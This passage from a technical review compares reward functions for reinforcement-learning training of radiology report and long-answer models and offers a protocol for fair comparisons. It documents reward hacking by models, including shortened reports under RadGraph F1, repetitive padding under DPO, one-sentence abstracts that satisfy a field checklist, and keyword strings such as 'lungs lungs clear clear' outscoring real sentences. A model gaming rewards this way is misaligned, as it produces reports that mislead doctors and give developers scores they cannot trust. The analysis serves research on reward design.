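Gundersen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, in December 2025. They started with RadVLM, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL trained with supervision on more than a million pairs of chest X-rays and texts. They then trained it with GRPO on four rewards: RadCliQ, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, and GLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference and takes the lower of precision and recall.

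The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01. RadCliQ and RadGraph F1 have quite different ranges, but the algorithm divided each advantage by its group's standard deviation, so this difference did not make the penalty relatively stronger for either metric.

The scores below are out of 100, except RadCliQ, where lower is better. CheXbert micro-F1 pools all 14 labels, and macro-F1 weights all labels equally, however rare.

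| Reward | CheXbert micro | CheXbert macro | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

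Three of the rewards improved every metric. Training on RadGraph F1 shortened the reports and worsened every metric except RadGraph F1 itself, with CheXbert micro-F1 falling by 15 points. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking.

RadCliQ came first on four of the seven metrics, including ROUGE-L, which the table omits, but its lead is small. BERTScore and GLEU, which were not designed for medicine, came within a point of RadCliQ on CheXbert micro-F1 and beat it on macro-F1 and GREEN. GREEN tends to favour longer reports, which might explain why it ranks RadCliQ's shorter reports below the other two. Length cannot explain the gain over the starting model, since the BERTScore and GLEU runs wrote reports of almost exactly the original length. The table gives one value per reward with no measure of variation between runs, so the order of the top three could easily change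 in a repeat, but the failure of the RadGraph run is much too large to be explained by such variation.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that RadCliQ depends heavily on wording. CheXagent-2, an X-ray model from another group, outscored the starting RadVLM on RadGraph F1, GREEN and both CheXbert measures. But its RadCliQ was much worse, at 1.45 compared with 1.14, probably because its phrasing differs from that of the references (its BERTScore was only 37.4).

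The reverse happened when Gundersen and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and trained the general-purpose Qwen3-VL directly on RadCliQ. It scored 1.05 on that metric, better than the supervised RadVLM. But its CheXbert macro-F1 (22.3) and GREEN score (25.8) were well below the supervised model's, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the wrong model.

### Why RadGraph worked in 2022

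Delbrouck and colleagues had raised CheXbert F1 by 17 points with a RadGraph reward. The 2025 experiment differed from theirs in at least four ways.

The first difference is the matching rule. The best results in 2022 came from RG_ER, which *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* calls partial matching. Gundersen and colleagues rewarded the stricter variant, complete matching. Complete matching also did worst by CheXbert F1 in 2022, but it still improved the score over supervised training, so the matching rule alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point fall.

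The rest of the objective probably matters more. The 2022 objective also included a BERTScore reward and a next-word loss, which pulled the policy towards texts of normal length. In the 2025 run, only a weak KL penalty opposed the RadGraph score. F1 can favour short texts when most of the possible facts are unlikely to match, and nothing else in the reward discouraged the policy from leaving sentences out. RadCliQ also contains a RadGraph score, but reports in the RadCliQ run shrank by only 17%, which supports this explanation.

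Delbrouck and colleagues also trained a far smaller network, and they used self-critical sequence training, which does not magnify small score differences as GRPO's division can. Gundersen and colleagues used a newer extractor, RadGraph-XL.

The run used complete matching as its reward, but the RadGraph F1 reported in the paper is the partial variant, according to its appendix. The rise from 19.0 to 20.1 therefore doesn't show how much the reward rose. The run trained on RadGraph also ended with a lower partial score than the runs trained on BERTScore and GLEU, even though those rewards contain no RadGraph score.

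There are two possible reasons why the reports became very short. Such reports may score best under complete matching, in which case the reward is at fault. Or the run may have settled on a suboptimal policy: leaving out doubtful findings quickly raises the reward, and once the policy stops writing them, no group contains a report that earns a higher reward by including them. In that case, a better search might have found accurate reports with an even higher reward. The complete-matching scores of all four runs and a run that combined complete matching with BERTScore would help distinguish these cases. Without them, the experiment shows that this reward failed in this setup, not that counting entities and relations cannot work.

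*REVA-PO* also reports that RadGraph F1 as a reward raised its own metric, while BLEU-4 gave better results on the other measures.

### What preference rewards do to accuracy

Learned judgements also have failures. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared a preference reward with a factual one on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had it write several answers to each new question and prompted it to grade how well each answer followed the instruction. The best and worst answers to each question formed a pair for DPO. For questions that call for facts, they made a second set of pairs using a score for how well each answer's claims were supported.

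The table gives results for biographies. Win rates are against the model trained on preference pairs alone, so that row is 50 by definition.

| Training | Win rate on general instructions (%) | Precision (%) | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Preference pairs | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Factual pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
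| Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Preference training made the biographies 22% longer, with 17% more correct facts and 31% more wrong ones. In one case study, the supervised model wrote a short biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, while the preference-trained model wrote a detailed one with many errors.

Precision also fell on a second test set, from 54.4% to 52.9%, but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the factual questions of a general benchmark. On all three sets, the preference reward produced longer answers with more wrong facts on average. Whether that counts as less accurate depends on whether a reader cares more about the proportion of false statements or their number.

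The factual pairs, by contrast, improved precision on every set, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons on general instructions. Training on both kinds of pair recovered the win rate and kept some of the gain in precision. Lin and colleagues also tried adding the two scores into one reward before choosing the pairs, which gave almost the same result (a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1%).

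The judge in this study was the policy's own starting model, so the results provide little evidence about how a preference model trained on careful human comparisons would perform. The evaluation also favours the factual pairs somewhat, because FActScore measures precision in much the same way as the score used to select them.

A judge that has the reference text can still reward length. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled four reports per X-ray from the model CheXagent and scored them against the radiologist's report, using either GREEN or BERTScore. The highest-scoring report became the chosen text for DPO, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected text. With GREEN as the judge, chosen reports were on average 6.9% longer than rejected ones. DPO amplified this small bias. The run with the best GREEN score produced reports averaging 140 words, compared with 56 before training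 and 58 in the references. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, word for word or with slight changes.

The researchers then chose a run using a corrected score, which divided GREEN by the report's length relative to the reference whenever the report was longer. The chosen run averaged 69 words, though they had not changed the preference pairs or retrained anything. Much of the extra length had therefore come from choosing among finished runs with the same score that had selected the pairs. The other training methods they tried lengthened the reports less. With Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from texts labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, even the run with the best uncorrected GREEN averaged 71 words.

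DPO with GREEN as the judge made reports longer, but it also raised an average of four CheXbert F1 scores from 47.9 to 51.4. DPO with BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, raised it more, to 53.7. For CheXagent-2, a stronger model that started at 55.1, GREEN gave the better result, 56.4 against 55.0 for BERTScore. A radiologist who marked up three sample cases found the GREEN-trained model better than the BERTScore-trained one. The best reward evidently depends on the starting model.

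### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in 2022 how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before quality suffers. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising while the large model's score rose, peaked and often fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score under reinforcement learning followed

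$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better curves, so a more accurate reward model can withstand more training.

This is a serious objection to learned rewards, but it is not a reason to prefer fact scores. The experiments included no fact score, and the argument is not specific to learned models. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE, a fixed formula, peaked earlier than the learned model. The result of comparing two rewards can therefore depend on when training stops, because a reward that leads after 100 steps may be past its peak after 1,000.

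### Joining a fact checklist to a learned model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, combine both approaches in a method they call KLCF. It does all its fact-checking before training begins:

1. The base model, a pretrained model without further training, answers about 13,000 questions.
2. An extractor splits the answers into claims, and a 72-billion-parameter model checks each claim against Wikipedia.
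3. For each question, the supported claims become a checklist, which has about 11 facts after filtering.
4. The supported and refuted claims serve as training data for a *truthfulness model*, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up.

In training, a second model marks each checklist fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $n_c$, $n_x$ and $n_m$ are the three counts, the factual reward is

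$$\tfrac14\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x+n_m} + \tfrac14\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_x} + \tfrac12\cdot \bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the truthfulness model's average probability for the claims in the answer. The first term rewards coverage of the checklist, and the second avoids contradicting it. The third applies to every claim, including those outside the checklist. The full reward adds a small term from a preference model to keep the answers readable, and penalties for excess length and bad format.

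Each component fails when used alone. With only the truthfulness model as the factual reward, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its recall on questions about Wikipedia topics fell from 0.66 to 0.37. A policy can evidently score well with the truthfulness model by making fewer and safer claims. With only the checklist, recall improved on the LongFact benchmark, but precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model. The checklist contains only supported claims, so it does not penalize invented claims about subjects it does not cover.

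Li and colleagues also trained the same models with GRPO on FActScore, so their study is one of the few online comparisons between a plain fact score and a reward with learned parts. The table shows their results for two starting points, the pretrained model and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Recall is SAFE's $R_K$ with $K = 64$. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

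| Start and reward | FActScore (%) | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no training | 46.8 | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| Pretrained, FActScore | 54.8 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 54.7 |
| Pretrained, KLCF | 61.2 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no training | 48.7 | 0.760 | 0.403 | – |
| Fine-tuned, FActScore | 57.6 | 0.780 | 0.406 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9 | 0.757 | 0.652 | 70.3 |
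| Fine-tuned, KLCF | 55.7 | 0.783 | 0.668 | 79.3 |

KLCF did better on every metric when training began from the pretrained model. When it began from the fine-tuned model, FActScore training gave a higher FActScore than KLCF, nearly the same LongFact precision and much lower recall. When FActScore training also rewarded the number of claims, most of the gap in recall and win rate closed. Much of KLCF's advantage when starting from the fine-tuned model therefore seems to come from rewarding coverage, which a fact score can also do, and less from the learned truthfulness model.

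The win rates need some caution because the judge was instructed to rank answers by both factuality and comprehensiveness, and training from the pretrained model lengthened responses from about 100 tokens to 700. In a sample answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney, from a third version of the model, KLCF corrected her birth date, Oxford college and American law school, but the new answer also had whole sections of generalities about "professional networks" and "public advocacy".

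The strongest argument for KLCF is its efficiency. The figures below are averages over 50 answers, and all three methods used the same hardware and 14-billion-parameter models.

| Reward | Seconds, one at a time | Seconds, in parallel | Searches | Input tokens (parallel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 | 10.6 | 52 | 56,700 |
| VeriScore | 235 | 10.9 | 33 | 334,000 |
| KLCF | 57 | 2.0 | 0 | 1,450 |

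In a real training run, scoring took 127 seconds per step with KLCF and 1,056 seconds with FActScore. Generating the answers and updating the weights took another 85 seconds in both cases, so a whole step was 5.4 times as fast with KLCF. KLCF's preparation took about 20 hours on four GPUs. In elapsed time, the 929 seconds saved per step make up for this after 78 steps.

Li and colleagues say the checklists and models can be reused for other model sizes. But they built separate ones for their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, because the method is meant to capture what each model already knows. A developer who changes the base model would have to rebuild the checklists and models or accept a poorer fit.

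The 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model also trades some accuracy for speed. It was right 83% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. It cannot look up uncertain claims, and it makes the same mistakes throughout training, so a policy has time to learn to exploit them. The checklist is limited to facts that the base model produced and that were confirmed against Wikipedia, so the reward can encourage a model to state facts it has already learned but cannot teach it new ones.

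### Other comparisons with a fixed starting model

A few other studies, all on X-ray reports, change the reward and keep the starting model. *SDR* (2026) tests several GRPO rewards on each of three small models. On Gemma3-4B, a reward for correct format alone left METEOR at 0.261, its value after supervised training, while a reward for exact matches raised it to 0.308. A reward based on Chamfer distance, which pairs each item in one set with its nearest neighbour in the other, raised METEOR slightly less, to 0.304, but gave a higher BERTScore than the exact-match reward (0.328 compared with 0.321). The format-only run serves as a control, showing that the gains did not come from reinforcement learning as such.

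*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares two rewards, a clinical F1 score alone and a mixture of that score and BLEU-2. Training on F1 alone gave a clinical F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046, while the mixture gave 0.510 and 0.081. Training first on F1 and adding BLEU-2 later gave 0.516 and 0.097. The paper concludes that mixing the rewards from the start sacrifices accuracy for style, but the 0.004 drop in F1 is weak evidence of lost accuracy, although the gain in BLEU-4 is clear. When Zhang, Malon and colleagues added a bonus for rare findings to their mixed reward, CheXbert macro-F1 fell from 6.1% to 5.5%.

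*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduces five training methods for long answers to general questions, including FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues. Two train on fixed preference data and three use online reinforcement learning, so the methods differ in algorithm as well as in reward.

There is little direct evidence on whether to use fact scores or learned rewards. Of the studies above, only those by Gundersen and colleagues and Li and colleagues train the same model online separately on a plain fact score and on a reward with learned parts. Neither study includes a reward model trained purely on human preferences, and neither had experts rate the competing runs. In both studies, a fact score alone did worse than a reward that also gave credit for coverage or overall similarity.

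### How to run a fair comparison

The problems in these studies suggest a procedure for a developer who has to choose between rewards:

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, algorithm, group size and number of samples. For DPO, draw one pool of answers from the starting model and let each reward choose its pairs from that pool. In a pilot study by Lin and colleagues, pairs whose chosen answers came from a model with access to retrieved documents cut precision on biographies from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though those answers were more accurate.

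2. Add two control runs, one with a reward for format only and one with a cheap measure of text similarity such as BERTScore or GLEU. A fact score or reward model that cannot beat the cheap measure is not worth its cost. Where no reference texts exist, a plain count of claims can show how much of a gain comes from length.

3. Put the rewards on the same scale, if the algorithm does not already do so. Score a few thousand samples from the starting model, and divide each reward by its average standard deviation within a group.

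4. Save checkpoints throughout, and plot each evaluation score against the KL divergence from the starting model. Two runs with equal numbers of steps may have moved very different distances. If one curve has peaked and the other is still rising, compare the peaks.

5. Give each reward the same number of trial runs for tuning, and choose among them with a metric that none of the rewards contains. Hein and colleagues could halve the length of their reports just by changing the score they used for this choice.

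6. Score every run on every reward, in exactly the variant used for training. If the run trained on a reward scores lower on it than a run trained on something else, the optimisation has failed, and the comparison says little about the reward itself.

7. Report the length of the texts and the numbers of correct and wrong facts next to any F1 score or win rate. Precision alone would hide the cost of silence, and a win rate alone would hide the cost of padding.

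8. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds. Many of the published differences between rewards are smaller than one point, and without repeats nobody can tell them from chance.

9. Have experts compare the best runs blind, and check the statements against the X-ray or the original sources instead of a reference text.

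## How the reward pays for omission and guessing

Some of the rewards in these comparisons made texts shorter and others made them longer, partly because of their formulas. Each formula sets a *break-even probability* for any fact that a model is unsure of. Stating the fact raises the expected reward if its chance of counting as correct is above this probability, and lowers the expected reward if it is below. The break-even probability can be calculated from the formula, but only experiments can show whether training leads a model to act on it.

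### Precision and F1

Suppose a report states $G$ facts, of which $M$ match, and the reference contains $N$ facts. Precision is $M/G$ and F1 is $2M/(G+N)$. Adding a fact that matches with probability $q$ raises the number of stated facts by one and the expected number of matches by $q$. Expected F1 therefore rises if

$$\frac{2(M+q)}{G+N+1} > \frac{2M}{G+N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{M}{G+N} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

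The same steps for precision give $q > M/G$. Adding a doubtful fact raises precision only if its probability of being correct is higher than the current precision, but it raises F1 if that probability is higher than half the current F1.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with calibrated probabilities gets its highest F1 by assigning exactly those labels whose probability is at least half of that highest F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this break-even probability is never above 0.5. Calibrated here means that, for example, labels given a probability of 30% apply 30% of the time.

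Expected precision is the average probability that the stated facts are true, so it is highest when a report contains only the surest one. F1 instead encourages guessing, especially when the model is weak, because a low F1 means a low break-even probability. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information about a label maximises F1 by assigning that label to everything. They saw this when tagging biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. With thresholds chosen to maximise F1 averaged over the terms, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002.

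A fact-overlap reward usually computes F1 within one report, so a wrong guess reduces the credit for the report's other facts, which weakens the incentive to guess. Suppose the model has six candidate facts, whose probabilities of matching the reference are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, and the reference contains six facts. Expected precision is highest when the report includes only the first fact. Expected F1 is highest when it includes the first four, even though the fourth probably won't match.

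### A likely error and a dangerous omission

If a report states eight facts and four of them match a reference of twelve, its F1 is 0.4 and the break-even probability is 20%. If the model assigns a 25% probability to the reference mentioning pneumonia, adding pneumonia raises expected F1 to 0.405, although the statement is probably wrong. Adding a pneumothorax with a 15% probability instead lowers expected F1 to 0.395, so leaving it out earns a higher expected reward.

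This calculation leaves out harm to the patient, whereas in ordinary decision theory the threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. If missing a pneumothorax does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a report should mention one whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a false alarm about pneumonia does as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 50%. On these assumptions, F1 favours the wrong choice for both findings.

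Lipton and colleagues draw the same contrast between a cost-based threshold, which is constant, and the F1 threshold, which depends on performance on everything else. In the effusion example, adding matching normal sentences raised the F1 of the report that denied the effusion from 0.50 to 0.78, which raises the break-even probability from 0.25 to 0.39. With the same evidence, a finding with a 30% chance of matching is therefore worth stating in the short report but not in the long one.

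A policy can also deny a finding instead of omitting it, and RadGraph counts a denial such as "no pneumothorax" as a fact. If 60% of the references for similar images contain that phrase, writing it raises expected F1 from 0.40 to 0.44. A policy that assigns a 15% probability to a pneumothorax then gains the most reward by ruling it out.

"Possible pneumothorax" would be more honest, but under RG_E it matches only if the radiologist hedged too. Only about 5% of the entities in RadGraph's training data are uncertain observations, so hedging will rarely reach the break-even point. This may be partly why Delbrouck and colleagues' RG_ER model matched none of the radiologists' hedged observations, although the extractor's poor accuracy on them could also explain it.

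Finally, $q$ is the chance of a match, which can differ greatly from the chance that the fact is true. Even when a model is certain of an old rib fracture, an F1 reward at 0.4 favours leaving it out if radiologists mention such fractures in only one report in ten. The same reward favours writing "unchanged from the previous image" if at least a quarter of similar references contain that phrase, even when the model was given no previous image.

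### Smoothed claim rewards

The reward that Chen and colleagues used for long answers starts from smoothed precision, $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ of $T$ claims have support. A new claim raises it if

$$\frac{F+q}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

With 10 supported claims out of 20, the break-even probability is 10/21, or 0.48. The detail term $\lambda\log(1+F)$ lowers it, because another supported claim also adds $\lambda\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}$ to the reward. With natural logarithms and $\lambda = 0.1$, the expected change in the reward is about $0.0542\,q - 0.0216$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds 0.40. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the break-even probability is 0.47, almost the same as without the detail term.

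An empty answer has a break-even probability of zero, so adding any claim with a chance of support raises the expected reward. When an answer already has 10 claims, all supported, a new claim must have more than a 91% chance of support to do the same. The break-even probability thus rises as the policy improves. The original model of Chen and colleagues averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, which puts the break-even probability at about 0.50. Their main trained model averaged 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims, which puts it at about 0.71. A claim with a 60% chance of support would have raised the reward at the start of training and lowered it at the end.

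### Rewards for declining to answer

For a short question, the choice is between answering and saying "I don't know". Let the reward be $a$ for a correct answer, $d$ for declining and $w$ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering pays when

$$ap + w(1-p) > d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{d-w}{a-w}.$$

KnowRL, the method of Ren and colleagues, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's confidence is above two thirds. *TIAR* (2026) shows that the threshold for an earlier method, TruthRL, which gives +1, 0 and −1, is always 0.5. *TIAR* itself replaces the 0 with a reward that depends on how often the model succeeds at the question, from +1 if it always fails to −1 if it always succeeds. This leaves the threshold at 0.5 but widens the difference in expected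 reward between answering and declining on either side of it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps +1 and −1 and makes the reward for declining adjustable. A reward of 0.3, for instance, sets the threshold at 0.65.

Some rewards make guessing the best choice at any level of confidence. *Abstain-R1* (2026) divides its training questions into answerable and unanswerable ones. On an answerable question, a correct answer gets 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1, so even a wrong guess scores higher than declining. On an unanswerable question, declining gets 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. If a model has a 10% chance of answering an answerable question correctly and can't explain what is missing from an unanswerable one, declining earns more on average only when the probability that the question has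 no answer is at least 79%.

| Rewards for correct, declining, wrong | Answering pays when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| +2, +1, −1 (KnowRL) | 2/3 |
| +1, 0, −1 (TruthRL) | 1/2 |
| +1, 0, −3 | 3/4 |
| +1, −1, 0 (*Abstain-R1*, answerable questions) | no minimum |

Other parts of a reward can shift these values. KnowRL also scores the facts in the reasoning and gives zero to reasoning with no facts. If the reasoning before an answer is fully supported and the reasoning before a refusal contains no facts, answering earns an extra point, which lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third.

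Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as KnowRL does, also moves the threshold. If one output in a group answers and the rest decline, then, ignoring the factual term, the answer's advantage after the division is the same size whether it is right or wrong. The threshold for that group is therefore one half, whatever the three rewards are. The effect is smaller in groups with more answers. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) also note this effect in *Honesty Is a Race* and leave the division out of their own training.

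### What training does with these thresholds

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the abstention rule with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70.1% of grade-school mathematics problems right before training. Correct answers earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and wrong answers lost $\lambda$ points (a different $\lambda$ from the one in the detail term). At an accuracy of $p = 0.701$, answering and declining earn the same average reward when the penalty is $p/(1-p) = 2.34$. The trained model answered at most 3% of new problems when the penalty was about 9, but kept answering when it was about 3, slightly above the break-even value. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such results to the model's accuracy rising during training, which increases the average reward for answering. They tested this explanation with a control on logic puzzles but not on the mathematics problems.

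With a penalty of 9, a model that applied the rule to each problem separately would decline the problems it solved less than 90% of the time and answer the rest. A model with 70% average accuracy probably solves many problems more often than that, yet the model stopped answering almost every problem. In measurements made before training on one of the logic tasks, an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdict on the others almost as much as on that puzzle, which may explain this. Training can therefore teach a model to decline or guess in general, even when the reward favours doing so only for some questions.

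KnowRL's results depart from the arithmetic in the opposite direction. On SimpleQA, the distilled DeepSeek model answered about 2% of questions correctly before training. At that accuracy, it would maximise its reward by declining nearly every question, but after training it still attempted 59% of them. The higher threshold also did not reliably produce more refusals. KnowRL led to more refusals than TruthRL with the DeepSeek model (40.7% against 37.7%), but fewer with Skywork-OR1, another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (37.7% against 41.7%). The formulas show which behaviour a reward favours, but these models did not get close to the policy that would maximise it.

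### Shorter answers under precision training

Precision favours short answers even when their claims are no more likely to be supported. Suppose each claim independently has a 50% chance of being supported. An answer with four claims will have perfect precision about once in 16 tries, and an answer with 20 claims about once in a million. If a developer samples ten answers and keeps the most precise, it will often be a short one purely by chance.

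Chen and colleagues made this kind of selection for their supervised stage, after which the model produced about a quarter fewer supported claims. They also observed that the more accurate answer in a preference pair tends to be shorter, since removing false statements shortens a text. A model trained with DPO can then learn to prefer short answers instead of accurate ones, so they matched their pairs for length.

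Training on precision doesn't always reduce detail, however. When Chen and colleagues trained online with smoothed precision as the only reward term, supported claims rose to 30.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell to 10.1. The total number of claims fell by about 12%, even though they warn that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter answers. The policy must have replaced some doubtful claims with safer ones. The break-even calculation doesn't cover such replacements because it assumes a fixed list of possible claims.

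FActScore does not penalise refusing to answer, which is the extreme form of saying less. Ren and colleagues tested a version of FactTune, which trains a model on answers selected for a high FActScore. After this training, Skywork-OR1 refused 56.3% of 300 SimpleQA questions, up from 21.3%, and its correct answers fell from seven to one. Its refusal rate hardly changed on the Chinese version of the benchmark, so the effect depends on the questions as well as the reward.

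Under the F1 rule, when the score is near 0.2, leaving out a fact helps only if the fact has less than about a 10% chance of matching. Gundersen and colleagues got very short X-ray reports from a RadGraph reward, and the rule can explain them only if much of the missing detail fell below that threshold.

### Stock normal reports

Most findings are absent from most scans, so normal statements are the most likely to match a reference report. When the reward is an overlap score, a stock normal report is a safe choice if the model cannot read the image well.

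Models can learn to write such reports without any reinforcement learning. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four chest CT report models, which they describe as trained on next-word prediction. The reports were fluent but repeated a few templates. The model with the highest ROUGE-L, 0.388, detected none of the abnormalities in the rarest quarter of the labels. The researchers' own system, which detects abnormalities before writing the text, found 63% of those abnormalities but had a ROUGE-L of 0.298. Rewarding text overlap would therefore have favoured the worse system, though these results don't show that a fact reward causes stock reports.

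A fixed report that describes a normal scan for every patient can contain fewer clinically significant errors than reports from a model that looks at the scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared such a report with those from 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models. Several X-ray models made fewer errors than the fixed report, but most of the CT models made more, because they reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

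Under an error count, stating a significant abnormality removes one omission if it is right and adds one unsupported finding if it is wrong. Stating it therefore lowers the expected count when it is more than 50% likely to be right, regardless of the rest of the report. On average, the CT models' findings were right less often than that. F1 over abnormal findings would rank the same reports differently, because the stock text would score zero and any model with one correct finding would beat it. So whether a weak model should guess or stay silent depends on which score the developer picks.

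### One sentence for eight fields

A score that checks a fixed list of items gives a model no reason to write about anything else. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write artificial scientific abstracts, so that others could use the data without seeing the private originals. Each prompt listed eight properties, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. Another language model read the generated text and filled in the same eight fields, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

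Training raised this share, but the model began to write single sentences instead of abstracts, which average around 300 tokens in the real data. One example that scored eight out of eight says only that the researchers tested whether a change to spatial memory formation in fruit flies preserves larval synaptic plasticity. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, fell sharply at the same time.

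The sentence satisfied one field, "no specific disease mentioned", by not mentioning a disease. It also got credit for an experiment with animal or cell replicates, although it does not mention any. The language model that read the text had evidently inferred them. Once all eight fields match, adding another sentence cannot raise the reward and may lower it.

The reward in this case measured whether a text followed its prompt, and the abstracts were artificial, so the example is not direct evidence about factual accuracy. But a reward based on disease labels has the same structure, because a report that gets every label right receives no extra reward for describing the size or position of a finding.

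### When leaving a fact out is honest

A shorter answer is not in itself a sign of reward hacking, because a model should leave out facts it does not know. It should not name a founder of Bellevue Hospital if it does not know who founded it, or guess a person's birthday if it has no basis for choosing a date.

Even a drop in the number of supported claims does not prove that a model is leaving out facts it can reliably recall. Suppose its answers used to include 20 claims that each had a 50% chance of being correct. Dropping them all removes about ten supported claims, but the model could not have told those ten from the others. A developer can test whether the model can recall an omitted fact by asking for it directly several times. If the answers are consistently correct, the model left the fact out for some reason other than being unable to recall it.

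The harm from an omission also depends on what the reader infers from it. Leaving a birthplace out of a biography misleads nobody, but someone reading an X-ray report may well take silence about a pneumothorax to mean that there is none. Corbière and colleagues follow this convention when they count errors, treating any abnormality that the reference doesn't mention as absent. An omission can be even worse when it leaves the doctor's question unanswered. If a doctor ordered a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, Corbière and colleagues count a missing "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error.

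If a pneumothorax has a 15% chance of being present, a report should not state that there is one, because the statement would be false 85% of the time. But the report can say that the image cannot exclude one, which is true and gives the doctor a reason to look again. A report that hedges on every finding is useless, and each hedge may lead to another scan, so an honest report would hedge where the evidence is unclear and the answer would affect treatment. Neither precision nor F1 distinguishes omissions in those cases from harmless ones.

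A model that stops reporting a finding after training may still be able to detect it, as some evidence suggests that training can change what a model writes without removing the knowledge behind it. On their logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded one verdict even without a proof, and some models learned to give it almost every time. Before training, they had fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. In the ten models that had stopped giving the other verdict, the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, in the right order 92–99% of the time. However, these were 3-billion-parameter models on an artificial task, and they made false claims instead of staying silent.

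## How the reward pays for filler, keyword lists and repetition

A policy can also raise its score by adding text that earns reward but is of no use to the reader. The remedy depends on why the extra text scores. Sometimes the extractor or verifier misapplies the scoring rule, by finding a fact that the text does not state or accepting a claim that it should reject. More accurate models would remove the gain. In other cases, a careful human applying the rule would award the same points, because the rule has no criterion for relevance, repetition or whatever else is wrong with the text.

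| Added text | Part of the scoring at fault | Would an error-free extractor and verifier stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of medical keywords | Extractor, and a matching rule that requires exact words | Partly |
| True statements off the subject | Missing criterion (relevance) | No |
| The same statement again | Rule for counting claims | No |
| Vague text on the right topic | Verifier | Yes |
| More detail, some of it false | Missing criterion (errors) | No |

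### Keyword lists

The supplement to *REVA-PO*, accepted for the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, gives an example in which a string of medical words, of the kind Delbrouck and colleagues warned about, scores higher than ordinary sentences. Two candidate reports are compared with a reference report of normal lungs, heart and bones. One gives the same findings in ordinary sentences and gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.500. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and gets 0.750.

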